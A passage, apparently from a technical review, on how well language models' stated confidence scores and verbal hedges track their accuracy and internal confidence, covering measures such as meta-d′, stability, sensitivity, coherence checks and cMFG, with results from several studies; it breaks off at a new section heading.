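Most prompts ask for a percentage, but models use few of the 101 available values. Dai and Wang tested six models on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used between 15 and 28 different values, and the three it used most made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100% confidence for 68.4% of its answers, and about 79% of those answers were correct.

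A model that treated its confidence score as a position on a scale would adjust the score when the scale changed. Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale from 0 to 60 and told the models that 60 meant no confidence. A report of 70 on the ordinary scale then corresponds to 60 + 0.7 × 40 = 88, and a report of 95 corresponds to 98. A model that kept writing "95" would be reporting a confidence of (95 − 60) / 40 = 87.5%.

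The models did not fully adjust to the new scale. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's reports covered 12.4% of the old scale but only 7.2% of the new one, and Qwen3-30B's share fell from 7.8% to 3.1%. With full adjustment, these shares would have stayed the same. Both models kept their reports bunched near the top, and their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than before. Raising the bottom of the scale only to 20 made little difference.

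Models often reported round numbers even on irregular scales. On a scale from 0 to 73, 76.8% of GPT-5.2's reports were multiples of five, although only 15 of the 74 permitted values are. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21.2% of a model's reports fell clearly outside the range. These patterns seem to reflect the familiarity of certain numbers more than an assessment of each answer. In two open models, the probabilities of the number tokens were also concentrated on multiples of five.

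Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20. They count a report as high confidence if it lies above a cutoff, set at 90% or 95% of the way up the scale, and calculate

meta-d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

H is the share of right answers given with high confidence, F is the share of wrong answers given with high confidence, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. If 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones received high confidence, meta-d′ would be about 1. Dividing meta-d′ by a second measure, intended to adjust for task difficulty, gives a score called metacognitive efficiency. Every model scored higher when reporting confidence on a 0–20 scale than as a percentage, with 0.95 against 0.92 for GPT-5.2 and 0.89 against 0.82 for Llama 4 Maverick.

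This advantage may come partly from the method. A cutoff of 90% includes the values 91 to 100 on a percentage scale, 19 and 20 on the 0–20 scale, but only 10 on a 0–10 scale, so it divides the answers differently on each scale. The improvement in calibration also depends on how the answers are binned. GPT-5.2's ECE on the general-knowledge questions fell from 0.082 on the percentage scale to 0.054 on the 0–20 scale with bins of equal width, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with bins that each held the same number of answers. The evidence that models adjust poorly to a new scale is much stronger than the evidence for replacing the percentage scale with any particular alternative.

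### Rewording the same answer

To test whether answers such as "Jefferson" and "Thomas Jefferson" receive the same confidence, Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group, Lᵢ. They define stability as

Stability = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ SD(confidences of the answers in Lᵢ)

Verbalised confidence scored 1.00 on SciQ and 0.98 on PopQA. The prompts demanded very short answers, which left little room for different wordings.

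Verbalised confidence is not highly stable in every model. Matta and colleagues measured the gap between the highest and lowest confidence within a group, which makes occasional large disagreements easier to see. On 200 factual questions, the gap averaged zero for Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 14B, but 15 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 40.5 points for Llama 3.3 70B.

### Comparing logically related questions

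Confidence reports on related questions can contradict one another even if each is perfectly stable. Matta and colleagues test for such contradictions with a set of measures called C1 in their paper and CoherenceBench in the conference abstract. The measures are based on an old argument about betting. If someone treats the reports as fair prices for bets, and the reports break the rules of probability, an opponent can choose a set of bets that loses that person money whatever happens.

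**Normalisation.** Only one person was the third president, so a model's confidences in all the possible answers should add up to 100%. Suppose a model gives four different answers when sampled repeatedly and rates them 90%, 85%, 80% and 80%. These add up to 335%, or 3.35 as a proportion, which is a deviation of 2.35 from the correct total of 1. For Qwen-30B's verbalised confidence on short factual questions, the average deviation was 5.055, about what a model would produce by giving six incompatible answers and rating each one close to 100%.

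The measure also penalises totals below 100%, which is harder to justify. The sampled answers may not include the right one, so a model could rate all of them at 0% without being inconsistent. The figures for Llama 3.2 3B fit this case. Its totals deviated by exactly 1 (100 percentage points), it gave no correct answers, and the calibration error of its stated confidence was zero.

**The product rule.** Some questions have two steps, such as "In which state was the third president born?" If a model is 90% confident that the third president was Jefferson, and 80% confident that Jefferson was born in Virginia, its confidence in the combined answer should be 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. In symbols,

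c(whole question) = c(first step) × c(second step, given the right answer to the first)

A model that stated 95% for the whole question would miss this value by 0.23.

**Monotonicity.** Supplying part of the answer shouldn't make a question harder. The model in the example is 80% confident about the second step when told that the president was Jefferson, so it shouldn't be 95% confident about both steps together.

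Matta and colleagues tested the last two rules on two-step questions from the MuSiQue collection. The table compares Qwen-30B's verbalised confidence with its sampling agreement, estimated from 16 answers to each question. The AUROCs come from the short factual questions.

| | Verbalised confidence | Sampling agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Average deviation from a total of 1 | 5.055 | 0 by construction |
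| Average deviation from the product rule | 0.060 | 0.257 |
| Questions that violate monotonicity | 4.9% | 31.0% |
| AUROC | 0.559 | 0.825 |

Verbalised confidence appears far more coherent on the two-step questions, but mainly because of saturation. A model that states 100% for both steps and for the whole question satisfies the product rule (1.0 × 1.0 = 1.0) and monotonicity. The problem shows up in normalisation, because several incompatible answers can't all be certain. Sampling agreement separates right answers from wrong ones much better, but its scores span the whole scale, so they have more room to break the rules.

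The 31% figure doesn't show that the model held incoherent beliefs on 31% of the questions, because sampling agreement is an imperfect guide to belief. Sixteen samples also leave considerable random error, and the rule doesn't allow for it. Agreement of 12 in 16 on the whole question and 11 in 16 on the second step would count as a violation. Matta and colleagues argue that sampling noise doesn't explain the effect of rewording, because the effect grew when they took more samples, but they give no such check for monotonicity.

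Even coherent beliefs can break this version of the rule. Suppose a person thinks Jefferson and Monroe are equally likely to have been the third president, is certain that Monroe was born in Virginia, and is 70% sure that Jefferson was. Their confidence that the third president was born in Virginia should be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 85%. If they then learn that the third president was Jefferson, their confidence should fall to 70%. This can happen only when different first steps lead to the same final answer, so it should be less common for questions whose answers are specific names or dates.

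Matta and colleagues also measured how two interventions changed sampling agreement. They compared Llama 3.1 70B with a version further trained on human preferences. The further-trained version had a lower calibration error (0.325, down from 0.365), but its AUROC fell from 0.591 to 0.498, no better than chance, and its deviation from the product rule grew by 15%. The paper's abstract says this training improved usefulness, but only calibration improved. Telling Llama 3 8B to think step by step reduced its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212 and its product-rule deviation from 0.244 to 0.144, but hardly changed the spread after rewording (0.498 to 0.488). Each comparison used one pair of conditions and 200 questions per task, so neither establishes a general effect. Neither tested verbalised confidence.

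### Forecasts and their negations

The betting argument also gives a way to measure how serious a contradiction is. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) applies it to predictions about events. If a model gives probability F(P) to an event and F(not P) to its negation, the two should add up to 1. When they don't, a trader can correct the two prices and make the same profit whether or not the event happens. The size of that guaranteed profit measures the violation:

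V = −2 log( √(F(P) × (1 − F(not P))) + √((1 − F(P)) × F(not P)) )

If a model gives 60% to an event and 60% to its negation, the violation is 0.041. If it gives 98% and 22%, the total is still 120%, but the violation is about 0.122, three times as large. The formula uses logarithmic scoring, so a difference of a few points matters more near 0% or 100% than in the middle of the scale. The same formula can measure disagreement between two wordings of a question, with the second wording's probability in place of 1 − F(not P).

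Meyer and colleagues' third request, for the probability that an answer was wrong, was in effect a negation check. The probabilities of right and wrong should add up to 100%, and DeepSeek's missed that total by 4.3 points on average and Sonnet's by 6.6. These errors are far smaller than those in Matta and colleagues' experiment, where the totals were around 600%. The two experiments used different models and questions, but normalisation is also a different task. A model can pass a negation check just by converting "probably right" into "probably not wrong" for one answer, whereas normalisation requires it to take account of rival answers that the prompt may never mention.

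### When the answer changes

To measure sensitivity, Xia and colleagues compare the largest group of equivalent answers, Lᵢ, with the smallest, Sᵢ:

Sensitivity = (1/N) Σᵢ |D(Lᵢ, Sᵢ) − D(Lᵢ, Lᵢ)|

D(A, B) is the average absolute difference in confidence between an answer from group A and one from group B. Suppose a model assigns confidences of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.80 to three versions of the answer "Jefferson", and 0.60 to "Monroe". The average difference between a Jefferson answer and the Monroe answer is 0.267. The average difference within the Jefferson group is 0.044, counting each answer's comparison with itself, so sensitivity is 0.222. Stability for the same question is 0.953. If all four confidences were 0.90, stability would be 1 and sensitivity would be 0.

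A simulation by Xia and colleagues shows why the established measures can't replace sensitivity. They created 100,000 artificial questions of varying difficulty d, with ten answers each, and each answer was right with probability 1 − d. They scored four artificial estimators. The oracle gives 1 to right answers and 0 to wrong ones. The question-only estimator gives 1 − d to every answer, and the constant estimator always gives 0.5. The random estimator gives each answer 1 with probability 1 − d and 0 otherwise.

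| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question-only | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Constant | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

The question-only estimator ignores the answers, yet its AUROC is 0.83. This is because AUROC pools answers to all the questions, and most right answers belong to easy ones. The estimator could help a user decide which questions to check, but not choose between "Jefferson" and "Monroe", because it would rate them equally. Stability alone can't distinguish the question-only estimator from the oracle, and the random estimator gets some credit if only sensitivity is measured. High scores on both measures rule out all three inferior estimators.

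With real models, verbalised confidence resembled the question-only estimator. The next table gives averages over the tested models, with P(True) and P(IK) for comparison. P(IK) depends only on the question, so its sensitivity must be zero.

| | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence, SciQ | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| P(True), SciQ | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
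| P(IK), SciQ | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Verbalised confidence, PopQA | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| P(True), PopQA | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| P(IK), PopQA | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

PopQA was the hardest of the four collections for these models. Their stated confidence on it was almost perfectly robust and stable, but had an ECE of 0.61. Over all four collections, GPT-4o's verbalised confidence had a sensitivity of 0.109, which was higher than the average but much lower than the 0.226 for its P(True).

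Xia and colleagues also compared how similarly the measures rank models and methods, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Sensitivity and AUROC had a τ of 0.26, much lower than the 0.64 for ECE and the Brier score, so sensitivity adds information that AUROC lacks. The strongest relation was between stability and sensitivity, at −0.80, which might suggest that a method can improve one only by worsening the other.

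Much of that relation could reflect how widely each method spreads its confidences. Squeezing all confidences towards a single value shrinks the differences between equivalent answers, but also those between rival answers. Platt scaling, a standard way to recalibrate scores, had this effect on token probabilities. On SciQ, it raised stability from 0.92 to 0.98 and lowered sensitivity from 0.17 to 0.04, while AUROC stayed at 0.68. Instability and sensitivity both fell to about a quarter of their former size, so token probabilities were no better or worse than before at distinguishing changes of meaning from changes of wording.

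The low sensitivity of verbalised confidence is also less conclusive because saturated reports have little room to change. Verbalised confidence did respond to the answers on PopQA, where its sensitivity was about 3.5 times its instability (0.07 against 0.02). That is not far below the ratio of about 4 for P(True), though rounding makes both ratios rough. A better check is whether confidence changes more between two answers when only one of them is right. For P(True), sensitivity rose from 0.231 when both answers were right or both wrong to 0.347 when only one was right. For verbalised confidence, it rose only from 0.084 to 0.089.

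Different answers also shouldn't always receive different confidences, although Xia and colleagues' formal definition of sensitivity requires it. A model undecided between Jefferson and Monroe could reasonably give each 50%. Giving each 95% would be incoherent, and normalisation would show this, but sensitivity is zero in both cases.

High stability and high sensitivity don't make a report reliable. One question in the study asked which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle. The right answer is concave, but a Llama model with 70 billion parameters stated 100% confidence in "Convex" and 0% in both "Concave lens" and "Concave". It still scored a perfect 1.00 for both stability and sensitivity, because it distinguished the answers by meaning and ignored their wording. These scores don't measure whether the model favours the right answer, which can only be checked with an answer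 key.

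## Faithfulness: does the report match the model's own confidence?

The Llama model that stated 100% confidence in "Convex" was wrong about the lens, but its report would still be faithful if the model gave that answer in all 20 of 20 attempts. If it answered "concave" in 8 of the 20, a stated 100% would be unfaithful, even when the answer was right.

### Calibration, sincerity and written reasoning

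Calibration describes a group of answers, whereas faithfulness applies to each answer separately. Suppose a model states 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time overall, so it is perfectly calibrated. When asked repeatedly, it always gives the same answer to half of the questions but keeps changing its answer to the other half. Its reports are unfaithful because 60% understates its internal confidence on the first half and overstates it on the second.

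A faithfulness score measures only the gap between a model's stated confidence and an internal measure of its confidence, so a large gap doesn't show that the model is insincere. Sincerity depends on intention, and a person who says "I'm certain" while privately in doubt is insincere because they know about the doubt and hide it. A model's gap could instead arise because it learned to write from confident text, because it can't detect its own uncertainty, or because the internal measure is poor. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call faithful uncertainty a form of honesty. They also warn that a model could learn to hedge from surface cues, such as a rare name in the question, without sensing its internal state.

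*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* distinguishes faithful confidence from faithful reasoning, which means that the steps a model writes down reflect the computation that produced its answer. Suppose a model answers "Jefferson" because the user hinted at it, but never mentions the hint. Its explanation is unfaithful, but its stated confidence of 90% would still be faithful if it matched the model's internal confidence.

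### Why faithfulness might be worth having

Yona, Geva and Matias argue for faithfulness, even though a faithful model can be confidently wrong, because they doubt that models can separate their right answers from their wrong ones well enough to avoid errors. They simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong on 25% of questions and whose confidence has an AUROC of 0.71. It could cut its errors to 5% by declining to answer some questions, but it would then withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found for realistic factual questions, it would still withhold about 28%.

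The paper's alternative to withholding uncertain answers is to give them with a hedge. If a model has 60% internal confidence in each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right, withholding them all loses 60 right answers. Hedging keeps those answers and warns the user that any of the 100 may be wrong. The paper proposes counting only confidently stated errors as hallucinations. Some of these would remain even in a perfectly faithful model, and the paper calls them "honest mistakes" that only more knowledge can fix. It responds to the objection that users prefer decisive answers by arguing that a model can hedge only the uncertain part of an answer, such as one date or one line of code.

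In the 60% example, the faithful report is accurate only because the internal confidence is calibrated. If only 20 of the 100 answers were right, a faithful "60%" would overstate the model's accuracy by 40 points. On the paper's account, "I am confident" would mean that the model is likely to give the same answer again, but most users would probably take it to mean that the answer is likely to be true.

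### Scoring one response

*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) introduced the standard measure. The first step is to split a model's response into assertions. For example, "Thomas Jefferson was the third president, and he was probably born in 1743" contains one assertion about the presidency and one about the year of birth.

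A second language model, acting as a judge, then scores how decisive each assertion is. The first assertion has no hedge and gets 1.0, while the second contains "probably" and might get 0.7.

To estimate internal confidence, the evaluator puts the same question to the model 20 more times and counts the answers that contradict each assertion. If none contradicts the first and two contradict the second, the internal confidences are 1.0 and 0.9. The faithfulness of a response with n assertions is

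Faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ |decᵢ − confᵢ|

where decᵢ is the decisiveness of assertion i and confᵢ is the internal confidence in it. The gaps in the example are 0 and 0.2, so the score is 0.9. Without "probably" it would have been 0.95, because the word understates an internal confidence of 90%. The measure penalises too much hedging as well as too little.

Counting contradictions differs slightly from sampling agreement, which counts only answers with the same meaning. "In the 1740s" doesn't contradict "1743", so it doesn't lower the measured confidence in 1743. Counting contradictions still has the weaknesses of repeated sampling as a guide to internal confidence.

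### Averaging over many questions

The simplest summary is the mean faithfulness of all responses, but a model can score well on it without adjusting its wording to match its confidence. Suppose a model never hedges, so its decisiveness is always 1 and its faithfulness on each answer equals its internal confidence. Of its 100 answers, 91 have an internal confidence of 0.95, and the other nine have 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.85. Its mean internal confidence, and therefore its mean faithfulness, is about 0.9.

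Yona and colleagues therefore introduced conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). The evaluator divides the confidence scale into ten equal bands, averages faithfulness within each band, and then averages the ten results:

cMFG = (1/10) Σ_b (mean faithfulness in band b)

For the model that never hedges, the band averages are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, so its cMFG is 0.5. Each of the nine unusual answers now counts as much as the other 91 together. This removes the advantage of being sure most of the time, but makes the score depend heavily on a few answers.

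Yona, Geva and Matias describe 0.5 as the score of a model whose decisiveness is independent of its internal confidence. That is too simple. If a model always writes with the same decisiveness d, and its answers cover the whole confidence scale, then

cMFG = 1 − ½(d² + (1 − d)²)

This gives 0.5 when d is 1, 0.71 when d is 0.7 and 0.75 when d is 0.5. A model could therefore raise its score from 0.5 to 0.71 by adding "probably" to every answer. A score above 0.5 doesn't show that the wording follows internal confidence unless decisiveness also rises with it.

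Models that use only part of the confidence scale create another problem. If a perfectly faithful model's internal confidence never falls below 0.6, six of the ten bands are empty, and filling them with 0.5 would give the model a cMFG of 0.7 instead of 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant called cMFG*, which averages only over the range of confidence the model shows. It sorts the answers into groups of equal size and weights each group by the width of its confidence range. The variant has no fixed baseline of 0.5, so a model that never hedged and had internal confidences spread from 0.6 to 1 would score about 0.8.

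### Results from 2024 to 2026

Yona and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models on PopQA, which includes many obscure people and works, and on Natural Questions, a collection of real user queries. When asked only for a short answer, the models never hedged, even when their repeated answers conflicted. The models' cMFG scores were between 0.52 and 0.57.

Asking the models to hedge when uncertain had mixed effects. It raised Gemini Ultra's score on PopQA from 0.54 to 0.70, the best result in the study, but adding worked examples to the instruction lowered it to 0.53. GPT-4 scored higher with the examples (0.63) than without them (0.58). In two of the best-scoring combinations of model and prompt, decisiveness was only weakly correlated with internal confidence. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently and stated some inconsistent ones without hedging, so part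 of the improvement may have come from more cautious wording in general.

These models are old, but the range has hardly changed. Yona, Geva and Matias report in 2026 that leading models typically have a cMFG between 0.5 and 0.7. Liu and colleagues measured an average cMFG* over ten datasets of 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.66 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.61 for GPT-5. They used a prompt meant to improve faithfulness, so ordinary use might give lower scores. GPT-5's results varied by dataset, from 0.50 on PopQA to 0.77 on the dataset where it scored highest.

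Unfaithful wording can also be underconfident. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* compares Llama 3.1 8B with a version fine-tuned on long worked solutions. On graduate-level questions, the decisiveness of the model's written reasoning fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after fine-tuning, with more self-questioning and corrections. The model's internal confidence, estimated from token probabilities and hidden states, rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89. Its faithfulness score, cMFG*, dropped from 0.82 to 0.53.

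### Who decides how decisive a phrase sounds?

Unlike a stated "90%", a word like "probably" has to be converted to a number before it can be compared with the model's internal confidence. Yona and colleagues define decisiveness as the probability that a reader would give the claim after seeing only the response, which makes human readers the standard. Readers disagree, however, about what these words mean. In the survey that the researchers used for comparison, the middle half of respondents put "probably" between 60% and 75%, and "we believe" between 65% and 85%. If a model with 85% internal confidence writes "we believe", a reader who takes the phrase to mean 85% will understand its confidence correctly, but one who takes it to mean 65% will underestimate it by 20 points.

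Researchers can't ask people to rate thousands of responses, so they use a judging model. These models' ratings are close to people's on short sentences with familiar hedges. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave sentences with "probably" an average of 0.68 and those with "likely" 0.71, close to the survey median of 0.70 for both words. On a more varied set of about 800 texts, eight judging models' ratings had correlations of only 0.51 to 0.68 with people's. GPT-5 had a lower correlation (0.55) than the older Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.68).

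Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, had a typical error of about 0.14 on short hedged sentences and 0.19 on longer texts. Errors of that size would lower a perfectly faithful model's score by roughly 0.1 to 0.15, so they can't by themselves explain scores of 0.5 or 0.6. They affect the 2024 finding that models never hedged unless told to even less, because unhedged statements are easy to score.

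The judge's instructions can cause more systematic errors. The prompt in the same paper gives maximum decisiveness to replies that avoid the question, and one of its worked examples scores "not enough information" at 1.0. A reasoning step such as "I can't tell" would therefore count as fully decisive. Another example gives 0.129 to a sentence saying there is little chance that anyone other than José Maria Arguedas directed *Mata*. That score fits the phrase "little chance", but the sentence would leave a reader about 90% sure that Arguedas was the director.

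Judging models also decide which repeated answers contradict an assertion, and they make fewer mistakes at this task. In a check of 300 examples for the study of uncertainty markers, the judge agreed with human labels 98% of the time.

### Does "probably" have a stable meaning for the model?

Judging a model by how people use hedges may be unfair if the model uses them in its own way. If a model wrote "perhaps" whenever its internal confidence was 90%, new readers would misunderstand it, but anyone who knew the pattern could translate the word. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tests whether models have such patterns. It calculates a "marker internal confidence" for each hedge, which is the model's average internal confidence across the sentences in one dataset where it uses that hedge. If a model wrote "I think" in three sentences with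 internal confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the value for "I think" would be 0.7.

The study gave 13 models questions from 11 datasets and told them to hedge precisely, with at most one hedge per sentence. It estimated each model's internal confidence from twenty further responses to each question. The analysis included only hedges that a model used at least ten times, and treated the absence of a hedge as a separate marker.

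The table shows values for Qwen3-32B on five of the datasets. SimpleQA tests knowledge of hard facts, HaluEval tests whether a model can tell if a response contains a hallucination, TruthfulQA tests truthfulness, and SciQ contains science exam questions.

| | SimpleQA | PopQA | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "probably" | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| "likely" | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
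| "might" | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| "possibly" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Internal confidence often depended more on the dataset than on the hedge. It was much higher for "possibly" on SciQ than for "probably" on SimpleQA. Some increase on easier questions is natural, because a hedge can cover a range of confidence and easy questions will fill the top of that range. But if the model used "probably" for about 70% confidence, it would mostly stop using the word when its confidence rose, and the average would stay near 70%. An average of 0.96 means the model almost never contradicted the answers it hedged with "probably".

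The other models showed the same pattern to different degrees. The researchers took each hedge's value from one set of questions and compared it with the model's internal confidence in new sentences containing that hedge. The average error ranged across models from 0.08 to 0.16 when the new questions came from the same dataset, and from 0.12 to 0.29 when they came from a different one. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. In eight of the 13 models, the values also correlated with accuracy on the dataset at 0.6 or higher, so they partly reflected how hard the questions were.

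Gemini 3.1 Pro looks unusually stable, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but it used all its hedges at similar levels of internal confidence. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of these levels was only 8% of their mean, compared with 29% for Llama 3.1 8B. It could be stable because its choice of hedge carried little information, as with a model that gives 90% to every answer.

A model might still rank its hedges in the same order across datasets, even if their values shifted. With unhedged sentences included, most of the models kept a similar order, with rank correlations between datasets of up to 0.90, but much of this came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. After the researchers removed unhedged sentences, the correlation fell in 11 of the 13 models, from 0.83 to 0.33 in GPT-5 and from 0.76 to 0.03 in Gemini 3 Flash. The main results changed little in the five models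 they checked when they required at least 100 uses of each hedge instead of ten.

The instruction to hedge may have made the models' usage less natural, and the program that extracted hedges sometimes picked up words that don't express doubt. For example, it counted "often" in a GPT-5 sentence about colder oceans, where it describes frequency. *MetaFaith* (2025) uses a prompt that tells models they are good at sensing their own uncertainty to make their wording more faithful by human standards. Such a prompt didn't help here. In all four models that the researchers tested with one, the values of different hedges moved closer together.

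A company that used a model for one narrow task could work out what each hedge meant on that task, but it would have to do this again for every new task. Even then, if the hedges correspond to nearly the same confidence, users would learn little more from them than the model's average confidence on the task.

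## Which internal signal should the report match?

A model's stated confidence can match one internal measure and be far from another, and each of the usual measures sometimes misrepresents how strongly the model favours an answer.

### Token probability and P(True)

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives "Thomas" a probability of 0.6 and then "Jefferson" 0.99, the full name has a probability of 0.594. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often take the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which here is √(0.6 × 0.99) = 0.77. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that this correction assumes long answers are no more uncertain than short ones, which is only sometimes true.

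Neither version solves the problem that the same answer can be worded in many ways. In an example from the same paper, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. A stated confidence of 90% in Paris would match the combined probability of the two Paris answers, but it would look 40 points too high if compared with the probability of "Paris" alone.

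P(True) avoids this problem because the model judges the answer as a whole. But it relies on the model judging its own answers fairly, and Kadavath and colleagues found that models tend to consider their own samples more plausible. P(True) is also close to a self-rating, so a model that accepted almost anything it had written would have both a high P(True) and a high stated confidence. The agreement between them wouldn't show that either reflected how firmly the model held the answer.

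### Repeated answers and semantic entropy

Sampling agreement counts variation between answers as doubt. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Georgia and answers "Atlanta" half the time and "Tbilisi" the other half. The model may be able to name both capitals correctly, and its answers may vary only because the question doesn't specify which Georgia the user means. If it took the question to be about the US state, answered "Atlanta" and stated 95% confidence, the report would look 45 points too high compared with the 50% agreement.

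Semantic entropy starts from the same kind of samples. The method of Kuhn and colleagues has three steps: sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate the entropy of the groups,

SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a smaller language model makes that judgement. In the example about France, treating all three answers as different gives an entropy of 0.94. Grouping "Paris" with "It's Paris" lowers it to 0.33. If a model's probabilities are unavailable, researchers can use the share of samples in each group instead.

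The result depends on how finely the grouping program separates meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The model sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The program put these answers in different groups, so the model appeared uncertain even though its answers were consistent.

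Semantic entropy is also an awkward reference for a stated percentage because it measures how much the model's answers to a question vary, not its confidence in any one answer. The five attempts at naming the third president (Jefferson twice, and Monroe, Adams and Washington once each) have an entropy of 1.33 whether the model finally answers "Jefferson" or "Monroe", although its confidence in the two should differ.

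If a model repeats the same misconception in every sample, entropy is zero and sampling agreement is 100%. Farquhar and colleagues' method detects what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They say explicitly that it doesn't detect repeated misconceptions. Tian and colleagues found that GPT-4's sampling agreement was much worse calibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, than on trivia, with an ECE of 0.445 compared with 0.078.

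That is a serious failure for predicting errors, but not necessarily for measuring internal confidence, because a report can match the model's internal confidence and still be wrong. GPT-4 chose much less confident phrases on TruthfulQA than on ordinary factual questions. If its samples mostly agreed, as the large ECE suggests, this caution made its reports more reliable but less faithful to sampling agreement.

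### Probes

Farquhar and colleagues tested a logistic regression probe, trained on the model's final hidden state to predict whether the answer is right. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a probe to predict semantic entropy instead. Once trained, this probe needs no repeated answers, but it would learn to predict low entropy for a misconception that the model repeats consistently.

A probe is reliable only if the patterns in its training questions hold for other questions. If the model got most training questions with rare names wrong, the probe could learn to predict an error whenever a rare name appeared, even where the model knew the person well. A justified report of 95% confidence would then look unfaithful because the question contained a rare name. Kadavath and colleagues raised a similar worry about P(IK), which might measure how hard a question is in general instead of what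 one model knows. They compared two models of similar ability with different training data, and each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, so general difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

Farquhar and colleagues compared how well several signals predict error across 30 combinations of tasks and models. The average AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for the probe, and the probe did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. These figures measure reliability, but they don't show which signal the model's report should match, because a signal could predict errors well by measuring difficulty that never affects the model's own preference between answers.

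### The same answer after different text

An answer's token probability depends on the text before it as well as its own wording. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured the effect of the preceding text in five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets, making 20 settings. Each model gave a short guess and the probability that it was correct. Kim and Kang then calculated the guess's token score (the geometric mean of its token probabilities) with different text before it, keeping the guess, the stated probability and the correctness label fixed.

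In the "bare" context, the user's message contains the question followed by "Answer:", and the model's reply starts with the guess. In the "answer slot", "Answer:" comes at the start of the reply instead, before the guess. In the "guess slot", the user's message is the full request for a guess and a probability, and the guess follows "Guess:" in the reply, where the model originally wrote it.

| | Mean token score | ECE | AUROC |
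|---|---|---|---|
| Token score, bare context | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token score, answer slot | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token score, guess slot | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |
| Verbalised confidence | – | 0.433 | 0.702 |

The average ECEs are almost equal only because opposite changes cancel. In the bare context the token score was usually too low, and in the guess slot it was always too high. For each setting, Kim and Kang calculated the gap between the two signals:

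g = ECE(verbalised) − ECE(token)

The average size of this gap was 0.304 in the bare context. Moving to the guess slot changed it by 0.287 on average and reversed which signal was better calibrated in 8 of the 20 settings. The AUROC gap, originally 0.145 in size, changed by 0.189 and also reversed in 8 settings. These counts include only reversals where the 95% intervals exclude zero in both contexts.

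Most of the effect came from the instruction to give only a short guess. With the reply still starting at "Answer:", adding that instruction to the question raised the token score's AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722. Also asking for a probability did not improve it. The short-guess instruction probably helps because a chat model often answers a bare question in a full sentence, which gives a one-word guess a low probability however sure the model is.

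The same reports can look very unfaithful or fairly faithful depending on where an evaluator reads the probabilities, although Kim and Kang don't calculate this effect. The models stated about 91% confidence on average when they were right and 81% when they were wrong. Their reports therefore exceeded the token score by at least 66 points on average in the bare context, but by less than 20 in the guess slot.

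The guess slot is also biased, because part of a guess's high score there reflects that the model selected it in that context. In the guess slot, the model's guess scored 0.187 higher than the answer it had given to the same question under a different prompt, while in the bare context the two scored almost the same.

The shift was at least as large in four bigger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. It was much smaller, averaging 0.071 for ECE, when the models chose among lettered options. Kim and Kang tested no closed models and none that reasoned before answering, so the size of the shift in frontier systems is unknown.

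### When someone else supplies the answer

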